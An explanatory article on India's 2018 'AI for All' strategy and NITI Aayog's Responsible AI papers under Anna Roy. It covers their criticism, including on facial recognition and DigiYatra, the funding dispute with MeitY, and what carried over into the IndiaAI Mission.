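# Reception, criticism and legacy of Anna Roy's "AI for All" work in Indian AI governance

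## What did Anna Roy's team at NITI Aayog publish, and what authority did it have?

Anna Roy is an Indian government economist who led the team at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, that produced India's first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) in June 2018. Its slogan, "AI for All" (usually written #AIforAll), meant that India should lead in AI for the sake of inclusive growth, with better access to doctors, schooling and farm advice as well as commercial gain. Between 2020 and 2022 NITI Aayog also published papers on "responsible AI", which set out principles for AI systems in India and ways to get people to follow them. None of these documents had legal force. India has since built a national AI programme and issued AI governance guidelines under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), but how much of either comes from the work of Roy's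 team is a matter of judgement.

### NITI Aayog's powers

The Union Cabinet created NITI Aayog, short for National Institution for Transforming India, on 1 January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, which had helped decide how much money the states received. NITI Aayog advises the central government and the states, designs long-term policy and monitors programmes, but it cannot allocate funds to states or make binding recommendations.

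In early 2026, members of parliament asked what authority NITI Aayog had left without those two powers. The Standing Committee on Finance's *Demands for Grants 2026-27* (2026) records the answers. The Ministry of Planning replied that other ministries send NITI Aayog their spending proposals for comment before approval. NITI Aayog's chief executive told the committee, "I do not say we have a veto," but said that a department that gets a very negative note becomes wary of going further, because the finance ministry's expenditure department will want to know how it answers the objection.

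This gives NITI Aayog real influence over ministries' schemes, which it can slow or reshape, but helps it much less with schemes of its own. For an AI programme, it needed a ministry to agree to run it and the finance ministry to agree to pay for it.

### Roy's position

Roy belongs to the 1992 batch of the Indian Economic Service, the civil service's cadre of economists. She lectured at Delhi University before joining, and spent most of her career in the finance ministry, with a spell in civil aviation, working on infrastructure, public-private partnerships and banking. She joined NITI Aayog as an Adviser on 1 June 2016, according to her service record (Indian Economic Service, *Anna Roy*). In January 2024 the government promoted her to Principal Economic Adviser, at the top grade of her service (NITI Aayog, 2024).

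AI was one of several subjects Roy handled. She signed the 2018 strategy as "Advisor (Industry)", and in a profile she wrote for the World Economic Forum's *Anna Roy* page, she described her work as the industry division and data management. By 2022 she was heading data management and "frontier technologies", according to her speaker's biography for a talk at the Indian Institute of Science, *Experimenting with new age instructions of policy*. NITI Aayog used "frontier technologies" to cover AI, blockchain and similar technologies.

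The end of her AI brief is harder to date. NITI Aayog's *Powers and duties of its officers and employees* (2024) includes a December 2022 order that still treats data management and frontier technologies as a single subject, and an early 2024 table that places frontier technology in a separate information technology division. The May 2025 directory from NITI Aayog (2025) lists Roy for data management, urban affairs and research only. The handover therefore came after 2022 and no later than May 2025, and all the AI papers discussed here came out before it. A year after that directory, Yugal Kishore Joshi had the information technology division and Debjani Ghosh had a new Frontier Technology Hub, according to the work allocation in NITI Aayog's *Norms for discharge of functions* (2026).

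Roy was still in post in June 2026, when the NITI Aayog (2026) directory listed the same three subjects under her name. According to her service record, she was due to retire on 31 August 2026. After losing the AI brief, she kept one link with AI through the Women Entrepreneurship Platform, a NITI Aayog initiative. As its head, she announced a programme with MeitY to support women founders of AI companies.

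### The 2018 strategy

In his 2018-19 budget speech, the finance minister told NITI Aayog to establish a national programme on AI. On 8 February 2018 the Committee of Secretaries, which brings together the senior civil servants of the ministries, gave NITI Aayog the narrower task of formulating a national strategy in consultation with ministries, academics and companies. NITI Aayog published the strategy on its website on 4 June. These dates come from a commerce ministry statement carried by SCC Online, which also lists four AI committees that MeitY had set up. They covered data and platforms; national missions in key sectors; skills and research; and security, law and ethics. Two arms of government were thus making overlapping plans for AI, and they later disagreed over funding.

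Amitabh Kant, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, signed the introduction to its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. The strategy argues that the state should lead where AI's benefits spill over most widely, because companies had so far adopted AI mostly where it was profitable. Indian farming, for example, needs several technologies at once and coordination among many parties, so a single firm may find the investment unattractive even when the benefit to society is large. On that basis, the team chose five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. Kant acknowledged that India was some way from producing pioneering AI of its own, and proposed to take advantage of its late start by adapting other countries' technology to Indian needs.

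The team named five barriers in the way:

- too few people with expertise in AI research or its application;
- poor access to usable data;
- high costs and low awareness among potential adopters;
- weak privacy and security, including a lack of formal rules on anonymising data;
- little collaboration in adopting and applying AI.

The team proposed two tiers of research institution. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) would do basic research, and International Centres of Transformational AI (ICTAIs) would turn it into applications, with companies closely involved. An umbrella organisation would set the overall direction. The team also suggested a "CERN for AI", an international agency for the hardest problems, named after the European particle physics laboratory. A shared cloud computing platform called AIRAWAT was meant to lower the cost of entry.

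For data, the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence proposed a National AI Marketplace with three parts: one for collecting and pooling data, one for annotation (labelling data so that a model can learn from it) and one for finished models. Buyers and sellers were expected to discover prices and learn which technical approaches worked best. The strategy also proposed annotation as a source of jobs for workers whom automation might displace.

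The proposals on ethics were less developed. Each CORE would have an ethics council, and the councils would form a consortium. This arrangement would cover research centres but not organisations that deploy AI, such as banks and police forces. For everyone else, the team recommended a data protection framework, sector-specific rules and the adoption of international standards.

The most distinctive idea was that India could be a "garage" for emerging economies, testing AI tools and supplying them to other developing countries. "AI for All" argued that a tool that works amid India's scale and shortages should work in those countries too. This gave it a foreign policy side as well as a domestic one.

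Roy explained the aims that autumn in an interview with Express Computer, *Niti Aayog Aims At 'AI For All'* (Michu, 2018). "The world is certainly looking at AI, but does India need it?" she asked, and which uses would be particular to India? She noted that most deployment had happened in sectors with commercial interest and said the government had to play a bigger role if inclusion was the aim. Her view had changed little by June 2026, when she told ANI that "AI is just a route" to solving problems of access in farming, health and education (*AI solutions should be harnessed to address challenges in farm, health, education*, Tribune, 2026).

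Despite its title, the document was a discussion paper. Kant wrote that it was meant to lay the groundwork for a national strategy, and that "specifics (e.g. execution and financial implications) have been consciously avoided" because they needed wider consultation. He called it an "essential pre-read". The June 2018 paper therefore listed institutions to build without settling their cost or how to build them. Leaving out these details may have been a sensible way to win agreement in four months, but it also put off the questions on which ministries were most likely to disagree.

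### The Responsible AI papers

The second body of work began with a workshop in December 2019. According to Justicia's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India* (2020), the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in India organised the workshop, and a first draft was presented to an international group of AI ethics experts on 21 July 2020. NITI Aayog then published the draft and asked for public comments by 20 August, preferably sent to Roy's government email address. NITI Aayog's *Working Document* (2020) opens with a notice that its content does not necessarily reflect NITI Aayog's views.

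The first draft divided the risks of AI into direct and indirect harms. Direct harms fall on a person about whom a system makes a decision, such as a job applicant whom a biased screening tool rejects. Indirect harms come from the spread of AI through society, and the draft considered job losses and the psychological profiling of voters. It covered only narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and left out general or superhuman AI. It concluded that existing Indian statutes already covered most of the direct harms but needed adapting, and that India had no guidelines specific to AI. The draft already contained all seven of the eventual principles.

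A second draft, on enforcement, followed late in 2020. Deccan Herald reported that comments were due by 15 December, and NITI Aayog later extended the deadline to 15 January 2021. Comments again went to Roy. The *Working Document* proposed voluntary self-regulation for companies in general and mandatory adherence for high-risk uses, defined as those that could significantly harm individuals. Depending on the level of risk, a company would declare its own compliance or submit to an outside audit. Public bodies buying AI would answer to an "ethical committee" that included a lawyer, a social scientist and someone from the community the system would affect. NITI Aayog had not worked out how to distinguish high-risk uses from others and asked the public for suggestions.

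The final version of the principles came out in February 2021 as NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021). Many governments and companies had published such lists by then. What was particular to this one was its derivation from the Indian Constitution, by way of the Supreme Court's doctrine of "constitutional morality", under which the Constitution's values prevail over popular moral opinion. The seven principles are:

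1. Safety and reliability: a system should work as intended, with safeguards for the people it affects.
2. Equality: a system must treat people alike if their circumstances are alike in the respects that matter to the decision.
3. Inclusivity and non-discrimination: a system should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of identity, deepen old social divisions or unfairly shut people out of services and benefits.
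4. Privacy and security: training data should stay private and secure, and only authorised people should have access to it.
5. Transparency: developers should record how a system is designed and how it functions, and open it to outside audit as far as possible.
6. Accountability: everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system must answer for their own part.
7. Protection and reinforcement of positive human values: AI should promote such values and not disturb social harmony.

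The third principle follows the Constitution most closely. Its list of forbidden grounds (religion, race, caste, sex, descent, place of birth, residence) is the same as the list in Article 16, which covers public employment. The seventh principle is the vaguest, since "social harmony" could support a rule against either hate speech or unwelcome speech.

Six months later, Satish and Syal (2021) set out how to put the principles into practice in *Approach Document for India*. Its central rule is that regulation should grow with potential harm. The enforcement draft had given a good example. Face recognition that unlocks a phone uses the same technology as face recognition for surveillance, but the risks are very different, so a single rule would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Under the 2021 paper's approach, government first assesses a system's risk, for instance through a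 sandbox (a trial supervised by a regulator) or a limited deployment. Where the risk looks low, it lets companies regulate themselves. Scrutiny rises with the likelihood of harm, and responsible practices become compulsory for high-risk AI and for any system that a public body buys.

Existing regulators, such as those for finance or medicine, would handle enforcement because they were considered better placed to do so. To keep them consistent, Satish and Syal recommended a Council for Ethics and Technology, an independent body of experts from several disciplines covering the whole digital sector. The 2020 draft had already proposed the council's name and a membership drawn from computer science, law, the social sciences, civil society and industry, after a review of advisory bodies in Britain and Singapore. The council would help regulators write AI policy, do research, and draw up model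 guidelines and ethics reviews, but it would have no enforcement powers. Like NITI Aayog, it would be an advisory body, so the scheme depended on regulators choosing to follow its advice.

The third part, in 2022, applied the framework to facial recognition. NITI Aayog issued it as a discussion paper, according to *Responsible AI policy* by CeRAI, a research centre at the engineering institute IIT Madras, some of whose staff had contributed to the two 2021 papers. The executive summary of NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI #AIforAll* (2022) credits the 2018 strategy with coining "AI for All", which was to be the "governing benchmark" for AI in India. By then the ministry MeitY was taking over as lead agency for AI, and *Pivotal regulatory considerations for AIforAll*, a commentary from the Delhi think tank Observer Research Foundation, addressed its advice on the 2021 papers to MeitY.

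### Who wrote the papers

In the acknowledgments of the 2018 strategy and both 2021 papers, Roy thanked the people who wrote them. Arnab Kumar, Punit Shukla, Aalekh Sharan and Tanay Mahindru wrote the strategy, Rohit Satish and Mahindru wrote the February 2021 paper, and Satish and Preeti Syal wrote the August one. Kant signed the introductions to all three, and Rajiv Kumar, NITI Aayog's vice chairman, signed the forewords to the 2021 papers. Roy also singled out the consulting firm Accenture for its "special contribution" to producing the strategy, and in 2021 she thanked the World Economic Forum as "knowledge partner" and Microsoft for enabling legal advice on the principles.

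Official biographies describe her role similarly. She "led teams" that brought out the strategy, a separate paper on AIRAWAT and the Responsible AI papers, according to India Science and Technology's *Anna Roy*, a profile on a government portal. Such profiles tend to flatter, but the signed acknowledgments and the address for comments support this one. Arnab Kumar's biography, Salzburg Global's *Arnab Kumar*, also names him as co-author of the strategy and credits him with setting up NITI Aayog's frontier technologies practice. It is safe to say that Roy ran the work and was responsible for it inside the government. The published papers don't show whether the garage, the marketplace or the seven principles were her ideas, her staff's or an outside adviser's.

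## How did critics and supporters judge the papers?

### The 2018 strategy

Early reactions to the 2018 strategy were mostly friendly, even from people who went on to list its faults. In *Ministry of AI?*, a June 2018 column for Business Standard, Sharma called it one of the best-researched documents to come from a government agency. The same month, the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian research group that works on digital rights, published *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, an analysis in which Abraham, Hickok and colleagues called the strategy a welcome step and then went through its gaps.

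Some of the gaps were in the choice of sectors. CIS wanted manufacturing and services included because of how AI might affect jobs and consumers' privacy there, and defence because India was chairing international talks on autonomous weapons that year. This is probably its weakest complaint, because Roy's team had deliberately picked sectors where companies would invest too little without the state. The neglect of disabled people is harder to explain. An earlier government task force had made accessibility one of its ten domains for AI, but the "AI for All" strategy did not take it up. CIS raised the omission again in 2020.

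CIS's objections about rights were more serious. For smart cities, Roy's team had suggested sophisticated surveillance systems and tools for monitoring social media, in the name of public safety. CIS replied that criminal law expects the police to have reasonable grounds for suspecting someone. The team had acknowledged the loss of privacy without insisting that such surveillance be lawful. The team had also left out what a person harmed by an AI system could do about it, and whether people could demand an explanation or opt out of automated processing. It relied heavily on industry to regulate itself, in a country with few industry bodies strong enough to do so. CIS preferred "co-regulation", in which an industry drafts binding standards and a privacy commissioner approves and enforces them.

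NITI Aayog later answered part of this criticism. Its August 2021 paper favoured self-regulation only where the risk looked low. *Responsible AI for All* (2022), its paper on facial recognition, applied the Supreme Court's tests for intrusions on privacy to the state's use of the technology. But *India's AI Policy Landscape*, a scholarly critique posted in June 2026, finds that Indian law still gives people no explicit right against fully automated decisions.

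CIS also complained that NITI Aayog had released the strategy quietly and without a call for public comments. NITI Aayog did invite comments on both 2020 drafts and on the 2022 paper, but the legal advocacy group SFLC.in found fault with the consultation on enforcement. Its *Our Comments on "Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll"* points out that the original deadline, which NITI Aayog later extended, allowed less than the 30 days in the government's own consultation policy, and that a slide presentation gave people little to comment on.

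The "garage" idea drew the sharpest criticism. The strategy described India as an "ideal test-bed", and CIS objected that a country without a comprehensive privacy law would be using its citizens as test subjects for technologies with unknown effects. CIS wanted safeguards first, and did not object to India leading other developing countries once they were in place. Five years later, Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, a privacy law with wide exemptions for the state.

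Aneja (2019), in *The Problem With India's 'AI for All' Strategy*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, criticized the slogan itself. She first argued that a model trained on existing records would have little data on large parts of the population, including many of the people "AI for All" was supposed to reach. Fewer than 30% of India's internet users were women, she wrote, and only 14% of rural women owned a mobile phone. Her example was the Manipal hospital group, which had brought in IBM's Watson system to help doctors diagnose and treat cancer. Doctors warned of misdiagnosis because IBM had trained Watson on American patients.

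Aneja thought the rapid growth in internet use would solve only part of the problem, though she cited a projection of 850 million Indian users by 2025. Most people found work, healthcare and welfare through informal channels, which would not produce usable data just because more people had phones.

Her second argument was that cheaper automation was drawing factories back to rich countries, which made it harder for India to employ its many low-skilled workers in export manufacturing. She argued that new skilled jobs would be fewer and would mostly go to different people, and that the low-skilled work AI did create, such as labelling data and moderating content, paid badly. Roy's team had proposed data annotation as work for people who lost their jobs to automation, so the two sides disagreed about whether such work was a remedy.

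The data argument has held up well. In *Navigating India's AI Governance Framework*, a brief for the Social Policy Research Foundation, Manjusha (2025) reports that only ten Indian languages outside the 22 listed in the Constitution had any language technology. The census counts 1,369 mother tongues. NITI Aayog accepted the general point in 2022, when it recommended that vendors of facial recognition give accuracy rates by gender, age and type of Indian face. The argument about jobs was a forecast, and Aneja put no number on the losses. NITI Aayog's answer was thin. Satish and Syal listed tracking changes in job profiles and retraining workers.

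By late 2019, the lack of detail on ethics was drawing separate criticism. ThePrint's opinion piece *Indian case studies talk about AI application but fall short* observed that the strategy gave specifics on where to use AI but only general guidance on how to use it responsibly. Fairness may mean different things in farming and finance, and a borrower needs an explanation more than a user of a translation tool does. NITI Aayog eventually worked out such details for only one technology.

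### The Responsible AI papers

CIS was more positive about the first Responsible AI draft. In *Comments on the Working Document*, Mohandas, Basu and Tandon called it the first policy document of its kind to refer to the Constitution and fundamental rights, whereas earlier ones had used the vaguer term "ethical AI". This matters in practice because courts can enforce fundamental rights against the state, but they cannot enforce a list of ethical values.

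Mohandas and colleagues objected that NITI Aayog had proposed ethics committees without explaining how they would fit among existing regulators or which level of government they would belong to. They also said it had not considered private contractors. They argued that when a company carries out a public function for the state, citizens must still be able to hold someone to account for violations of their rights. They wanted contracts to state who is liable, how often auditors inspect the system, and that the company might have to publish its source code if somebody challenged the algorithm in court. They also noted that the draft treated everyone as a "user", even though a police officer who runs a face search is a user in a very different sense from the person it identifies.

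The 2022 paper addressed much of this. It recommended one ethics committee for the agency that buys a system and another for the company that builds it, and said the contract should publicly record the vendor's responsibility for errors and bias. The paper now specified where the committees would sit, but each agency would set up the body meant to oversee it.

Than, Gupta and Jauhar (2021), in *Critical Analysis of "Responsible AI #AIforAll"*, were more critical of the finished principles. They faulted the document for too little Indian context, "epistemic incompleteness" (roughly, gaps in the knowledge behind it), inaccuracies, and a deterministic framing, which usually means treating the path of technology as fixed and leaving society to adapt. They still thought it could become a model for other developing countries. Their first criticism is compatible with CIS's praise, since a document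 can take its principles from the Indian Constitution and still say little about how AI works in Indian conditions. NITI Aayog then brought in one of the critics, Ameen Jauhar. Roy's acknowledgments in the 2022 paper thank him, and his organisation, the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, helped develop the paper. It dealt with an Indian project and the difficulty of recognising Indian faces, so it answered at least the complaint about context.

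Critics also questioned the constitutional grounding. In *Recommendations and Suggestions on the NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, a study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University (Singh, Kansra and colleagues, 2022) complained that NITI Aayog kept invoking "constitutional morality" without properly defining it or showing how the seven principles followed from it. The group wanted to add two principles: that the government may not interfere with people's liberties without a valid law, and that anyone it wrongs has a right to a remedy. Both would have posed a problem for the government, which was already using facial recognition without a specific statute. MeitY did not settle the matter in 2025, when it adapted its own principles from those of a Reserve Bank of India committee.

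The Observer Research Foundation called NITI Aayog's approach "creditable" but found it incomplete in three ways. First, the approach made regulation depend on risk but provided no scale for measuring it. The European Union's draft AI law had four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable. An Indian regulator had no benchmark for deciding when legislation should replace self-regulation. *India's AI Policy Landscape* finds that India still lacked a binding scale in 2026.

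The second gap was the lack of membership rules for the proposed Council for Ethics and Technology. The foundation had reason to worry, since MeitY's four AI committees of 2018 had included no legal experts or social scientists. The government has since created an AI Governance Group and a Technology & Policy Expert Committee, according to a February 2026 note from its press office, PIB. These bodies have roughly the role NITI Aayog intended for the council. The third gap was that NITI Aayog had no plan for checking AI systems already in use, such as facial recognition in schools.

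### Facial recognition, from schools to airports

Delhi and Tamil Nadu had adopted facial recognition to take school attendance. The Observer Research Foundation objected that the technology put children's privacy at risk and had trouble identifying them accurately. The trials that the August 2021 paper proposed came too late for schools that already had the cameras. Satish and Syal mentioned existing laws that might cover some of the risks, but did not assign anyone to check whether the schools complied.

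In 2022, NITI Aayog chose DigiYatra as its detailed case study. The scheme lets air travellers pass through airport checkpoints by showing their faces. It uses one-to-one matching, in which software compares a live face with one stored image, much as a phone does when it unlocks. Police searches usually use one-to-many matching, which compares a face with images of many people.

NITI Aayog was not a detached reviewer. In 2021 the foundation that runs DigiYatra had asked it to find a start-up to develop the central system, and NITI Aayog had set up an expert committee and run a competition with partners including Amazon Web Services. The paper discloses this, and its review is still fairly critical. DigiYatra's policy promised to delete facial data 24 hours after departure, but also let operators change the deletion settings for security reasons and share passengers' data with any government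 agency. NITI Aayog wanted written rules for both. It also recommended that:

- facial recognition never become mandatory;
- adults give their own consent instead of leaving it to the "head of the family";
- agencies publish error rates for different groups of people;
- a new data protection law bind state agencies, including the police.

SFLC.in welcomed the paper. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, describes its own response as broadly supportive, with requests for further safeguards (DSCI, 2025). The digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation had a more mixed view. Its *Brief explainer on Niti Aayog's discussion paper on facial recognition technology* calls the publication commendable, but Jain, in *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper*, set out a long list of objections that the group had drafted with Anupam Guha of the engineering institute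 IIT Bombay.

The main criticism was that NITI Aayog had barely dealt with the police. The foundation had counted at least 29 facial recognition projects run by state and city forces, as well as a national system under development. I think this is the best criticism of the paper, because DigiYatra is an easy case for principles built around consent. A passenger who dislikes it can show an identity card to a guard instead, but someone whom a police camera picks out of the crowd at a protest has no such choice.

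Jain also doubted one of NITI Aayog's technical remedies, which was for developers to build systems that can show which parts of a face produced a match. Knowing that the match came from the nose rather than the ears would not help an officer who had arrested the wrong person, and hardly anyone had deployed such a system. Jain calculated that a 2% failure rate would leave about 1,886 people a day unverified at Bengaluru airport, which handled 94,330 travellers on 21 October 2022. The 2% is an assumption, and the calculation treats every traveller as a DigiYatra user, so it only illustrates the scale of the problem.

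The foundation wanted a complete ban on police use. Singh and colleagues asked for a moratorium on every use until Parliament legislated, and on police use until the technology was 100 percent accurate. If Jain is right that statistical systems always make some errors, the accuracy condition would amount to a permanent ban on police use.

None of this could have affected DigiYatra's launch, because comments to Roy closed on 30 November 2022 and the scheme opened at Delhi, Bengaluru and Varanasi airports the next day, according to Internet Freedom Foundation's *We wrote to the Ministry of Civil Aviation*, which urged the ministry to stop it. The 2023 data protection Act then went against NITI Aayog's advice on the state. Section 17 lets the central government exempt state bodies from core duties, such as giving notice and erasing data, on grounds that include security and public order. Parliament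 has passed no statute on facial recognition. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) still described NITI Aayog's discussion paper, which the police did not have to follow, as the only official discourse on the technology in India.

### Did it matter that the papers were non-binding?

The principles in NITI Aayog's papers do not create legal rights. If a biased system refuses someone a loan, that person cannot sue the bank for breaching the principle of equality, and no regulator can fine the bank for that breach. The applicant has to rely on a statute that covers the case or, where the state is responsible, on a fundamental right.

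Non-binding papers also cannot make an intrusion on privacy lawful. Since the Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy in 2017, the state has needed a valid law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means to restrict that right. Carnegie Endowment (2020) reports that when the Internet Freedom Foundation asked for the legal basis of the national police facial recognition system, the home ministry cited a 2009 Cabinet note. A Cabinet note is a procedural document, not a law. By the same reasoning, a police force could follow all seven of NITI Aayog's principles and still lack legal authority for its cameras.

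The critics argued that a principle changes behaviour only when someone has a duty to follow it and someone else can enforce that duty. SFLC.in said that the oversight body in the 2020 draft would work in a "regulatory vacuum", with no statute behind it, no remedies for citizens and no clear boundary with the financial regulators. In *Ensuring that AI technology genuinely benefits the users*, the Internet Freedom Foundation asked for robust regulation of the private sector and restrictions on certain uses. Singh and colleagues called DigiYatra's promises of self-regulation a "myth" without legislation.

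Manjusha went further in 2025, arguing that responsible AI remains a "shallow promise" unless it starts from the histories of exclusion that produced today's inequalities and gives marginalised groups a share in designing and governing the systems. A binding AI law would not by itself meet that demand, since Parliament could pass one without consulting Dalit or Adivasi communities. NITI Aayog had met a small part of the demand with its third principle and the committee seat for someone from the affected community.

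Supporters of flexible guidance argue that regulators can't know enough about AI to set detailed rules in advance. The Observer Research Foundation pointed out that traditional regulation has to specify what firms must do, which is difficult when nobody can foresee every use of AI or trace how a system reached its result. It cited the government's Economic Survey of 2020-21, which argued that Indian administrators make their decisions more opaque by trying to anticipate every possibility. Even *India's AI Policy Landscape*, which is harshly critical on rights, supports India's decision to avoid a single law for all AI and let sector regulators apply existing laws.

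Critics and supporters disagree less than they seem to, because a rule can be both flexible and binding. The Observer Research Foundation's example of good flexible regulation was the aviation ministry's gradual approach to drone deliveries, which used experiments and industry feedback under the binding Drone Rules 2021. The compulsory part of Satish and Syal's scheme needed legislation, which NITI Aayog had no power to enact. Much of the blame for the papers' lack of force therefore belongs to the ministries and Parliament. Roy's team is more open to criticism for omitting a risk scale, which it could have drafted. Without one, even a willing regulator would not have known where the compulsory part began.

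*India's AI Policy Landscape* concludes that Indian policy still refers to rights but leaves them hard to enforce. The 2023 Act creates duties for companies that handle personal data, with heavy penalties, a Data Protection Board and appeals to a tribunal. But it also deletes an older provision that let people seek compensation for negligent handling of their data. Because the Act covers only data, a person wrongly refused credit or a welfare benefit by an algorithm still has no clear right to learn why or to contest the result.

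## Why was the programme not carried out as planned, and how much of it reached the IndiaAI Mission?

NITI Aayog's programme stalled because MeitY also wanted to run national AI policy, and NITI Aayog had no power to go ahead without the Cabinet. The Cabinet approved a national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, only in March 2024, nearly six years after the strategy, and gave it to MeitY. The mission kept the idea of cheap shared computing but dropped the network of research institutes. It also added a plan to build large Indian AI models, which Roy's team had not proposed.

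### The 2019 request and the dispute with MeitY

A large new scheme in India normally goes to the finance ministry's Expenditure Finance Committee, which examines the cost, and then to the Cabinet. By May 2019, NITI Aayog had circulated a note asking the Cabinet for Rs 7,500 crore (75 billion rupees), according to Business Today's *Niti Aayog pushes for Rs 7,500-crore proposal for AI platform, research institutes* (2019). The money would pay for five COREs, 20 ICTAIs and AIRAWAT over three years.

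MeitY had its own plans, and said in January 2019 that a national AI centre would open by July. In February Piyush Goyal, then finance minister, announced that the centre would be the hub for a group of centres of excellence, with nine priority areas, but did not say who would run it. By June the whole project was held up because this was still undecided, Alawadhi and Roychoudhury reported in *National artificial intelligence unit stuck for lack of anchor department*.

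The two plans were very different in size. MeitY wanted a national AI portal, some applications, and trials in health and education. It said it could run the programme for Rs 470-480 crore, according to Analytics Insight, and later asked for about Rs 400 crore. Inc42's *Govt Appoints New Committee To Resolve NITI, MeitY's Conflict Over AI Mission* reports that MeitY officials complained at a meeting between ministries in August 2019 that the plans overlapped, and asked the finance ministry to intervene. A NITI Aayog official countered that AI could not be the monopoly of a single ministry, ElectronicsB2B reported. The complaint was only partly fair. Both sides wanted new AI centres and work in health and education, but press accounts of MeitY's plan mention nothing like AIRAWAT.

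In September the finance ministry seemed to side with NITI Aayog. An official quoted by Analytics India Magazine said the expenditure committee had cleared Rs 7,000 crore up to 2024-25, and that NITI Aayog would probably be the "line ministry", the department that runs a scheme and is accountable for its spending. The total was close to NITI Aayog's request, but it had to last at least five years instead of three, which cut the yearly average from Rs 2,500 crore to Rs 1,400 crore or less.

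The "long-standing tiff" over who would be in charge (Roychoudhury and Alawadhi, *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal*) continued after the clearance. In October the government set up a panel under K. VijayRaghavan, its principal scientific adviser, to remove duplication and give each agency a role. Roy was not on the panel. Besides VijayRaghavan, its members were NITI Aayog's chief executive and the top civil servants of MeitY and the Department of Science and Technology, according to *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles* (Hunt, 2019).

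That December, members of parliament asked how far the government had got with the strategy. The Ministry of Planning replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the implementation mechanism was still "being finalised". It added that the science department, which was already running a national mission on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software), would follow the strategy's recommendations in the AI part of that mission.

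In 2020 the government reportedly gave the programme to MeitY, with NITI Aayog helping with planning and support. MeitY's plan was much smaller, but MeitY had the better claim to run one because it was a ministry with its own schemes and budget, while NITI Aayog was an advisory body seeking a role beyond advice.

### From 2020 to the Cabinet's approval

The 2020 decision determined who would run the programme but not what it would contain. The expenditure committee had cleared NITI Aayog's proposal, and MeitY's own was a small fraction of the size. To spend close to the amount requested in 2019, MeitY had to design a new programme and get it approved, which probably explains much of the delay that followed.

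In the meantime MeitY ran smaller projects. In January 2021 it began offering AI services such as chatbots and speech recognition on the government's cloud, and in July 2022 it launched Bhashini, a translation platform for Indian languages. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 then led many governments to prioritise large language models. An expert group convened by MeitY reported on computing, data, skills and other subjects in October 2023. The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024.

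The mission's budget is Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years. The total is more than NITI Aayog had requested, but the yearly average of about Rs 2,074 crore is less, even before adjusting for inflation.

### What the mission kept, dropped and added

The budget figures below come from *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, a report by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that reached Parliament on 30 March 2026. The last two columns compare each part with NITI Aayog's proposals.

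| Part of the mission | Budget (Rs crore) | Share of total | Closest NITI Aayog proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563.36 | 44.0% | AIRAWAT | Carried over in a different form |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% | COREs | Mostly new: pays for large AI models |
| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 1.9% | National AI Marketplace | Partly carried over, without the trading |
| Application Development | 689.05 | 6.6% | ICTAIs and the five chosen sectors | Carried over with a different list of sectors |
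| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% | Measures against the shortage of AI experts | Carried over |
| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% | None in the 2019 request | New as a large budget item |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% | Ethics councils and the Responsible AI papers | Partly carried over, as research projects |

Overheads and contingencies take the remaining Rs 102.69 crore.

The biggest loss was the research network of COREs and ICTAIs, which had been at the centre of the 2019 request. None of the mission's seven parts funds an equivalent, and the umbrella organisation and the "CERN for AI" are missing too. Outside the mission, the government has set up AI centres of excellence for healthcare, agriculture and sustainable cities, and in 2025 it announced another for education, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025). Roy's team chose the same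 four sectors in 2018, along with transport, but almost any Indian development plan would include these four.

The IndiaAI Mission includes part of the data marketplace proposed in 2018. MeitY's platform, AIKosh, gives free access to datasets and models, so it cannot help buyers and sellers discover a price, which was one purpose of the proposal. The mission comes closer to the proposal to create jobs in data annotation, as it is setting up data labs in smaller cities with courses that include annotation.

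The mission reversed the 2018 approach to home-grown technology. Kant had wanted India to adapt other countries' technology, but MeitY now wants "technological self-reliance", and the Innovation Centre pays Indian companies and universities to build foundation models, which are large models that other developers can adapt to many uses. The change makes sense because a few foreign companies came to control the best models after 2018, and most of these worked better in English than in Indian languages. But it makes the mission harder to describe as the 2018 strategy with more money.

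The mission's budget for Safe and Trusted AI is a fifth of what it sets aside for overheads. By the end of 2025, Safe and Trusted AI was funding 13 projects on subjects such as reducing bias, explaining a model's decisions and auditing algorithms. It also houses the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which works through universities and other partners. The subjects resemble those of the Responsible AI papers, but this part of the mission develops tools and checklists that it cannot require anyone to use. Because regulators are not enforcing rules with money of their own, the small budget suggests that responsible AI was a low priority.

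### What happened to AIRAWAT

NITI Aayog was still promoting AIRAWAT while the VijayRaghavan panel was supposed to be resolving the dispute. In January 2020, NITI Aayog published *AIRAWAT*, a paper on how to govern and pay for the platform, with an appendix on two foreign supercomputers, Summit in the United States and ABCI in Japan. The name was later given to a supercomputer that MeitY funded at the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in Pune. That machine ranked 75th in the world on the June 2023 Top500 list.

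A single machine in Pune fell far short of the national platform NITI Aayog had wanted. The mission's computing scheme comes closer, although it works differently. Private companies bid to supply graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, at an hourly rate. The lowest bid sets the price for each type of chip. Researchers, start-ups and public bodies book time through a government portal, and the state pays up to 40% of the cost for those who qualify. Bids have averaged about Rs 115 an hour, and the committee gives the subsidised price as under Rs 65, against more than Rs 200 elsewhere.

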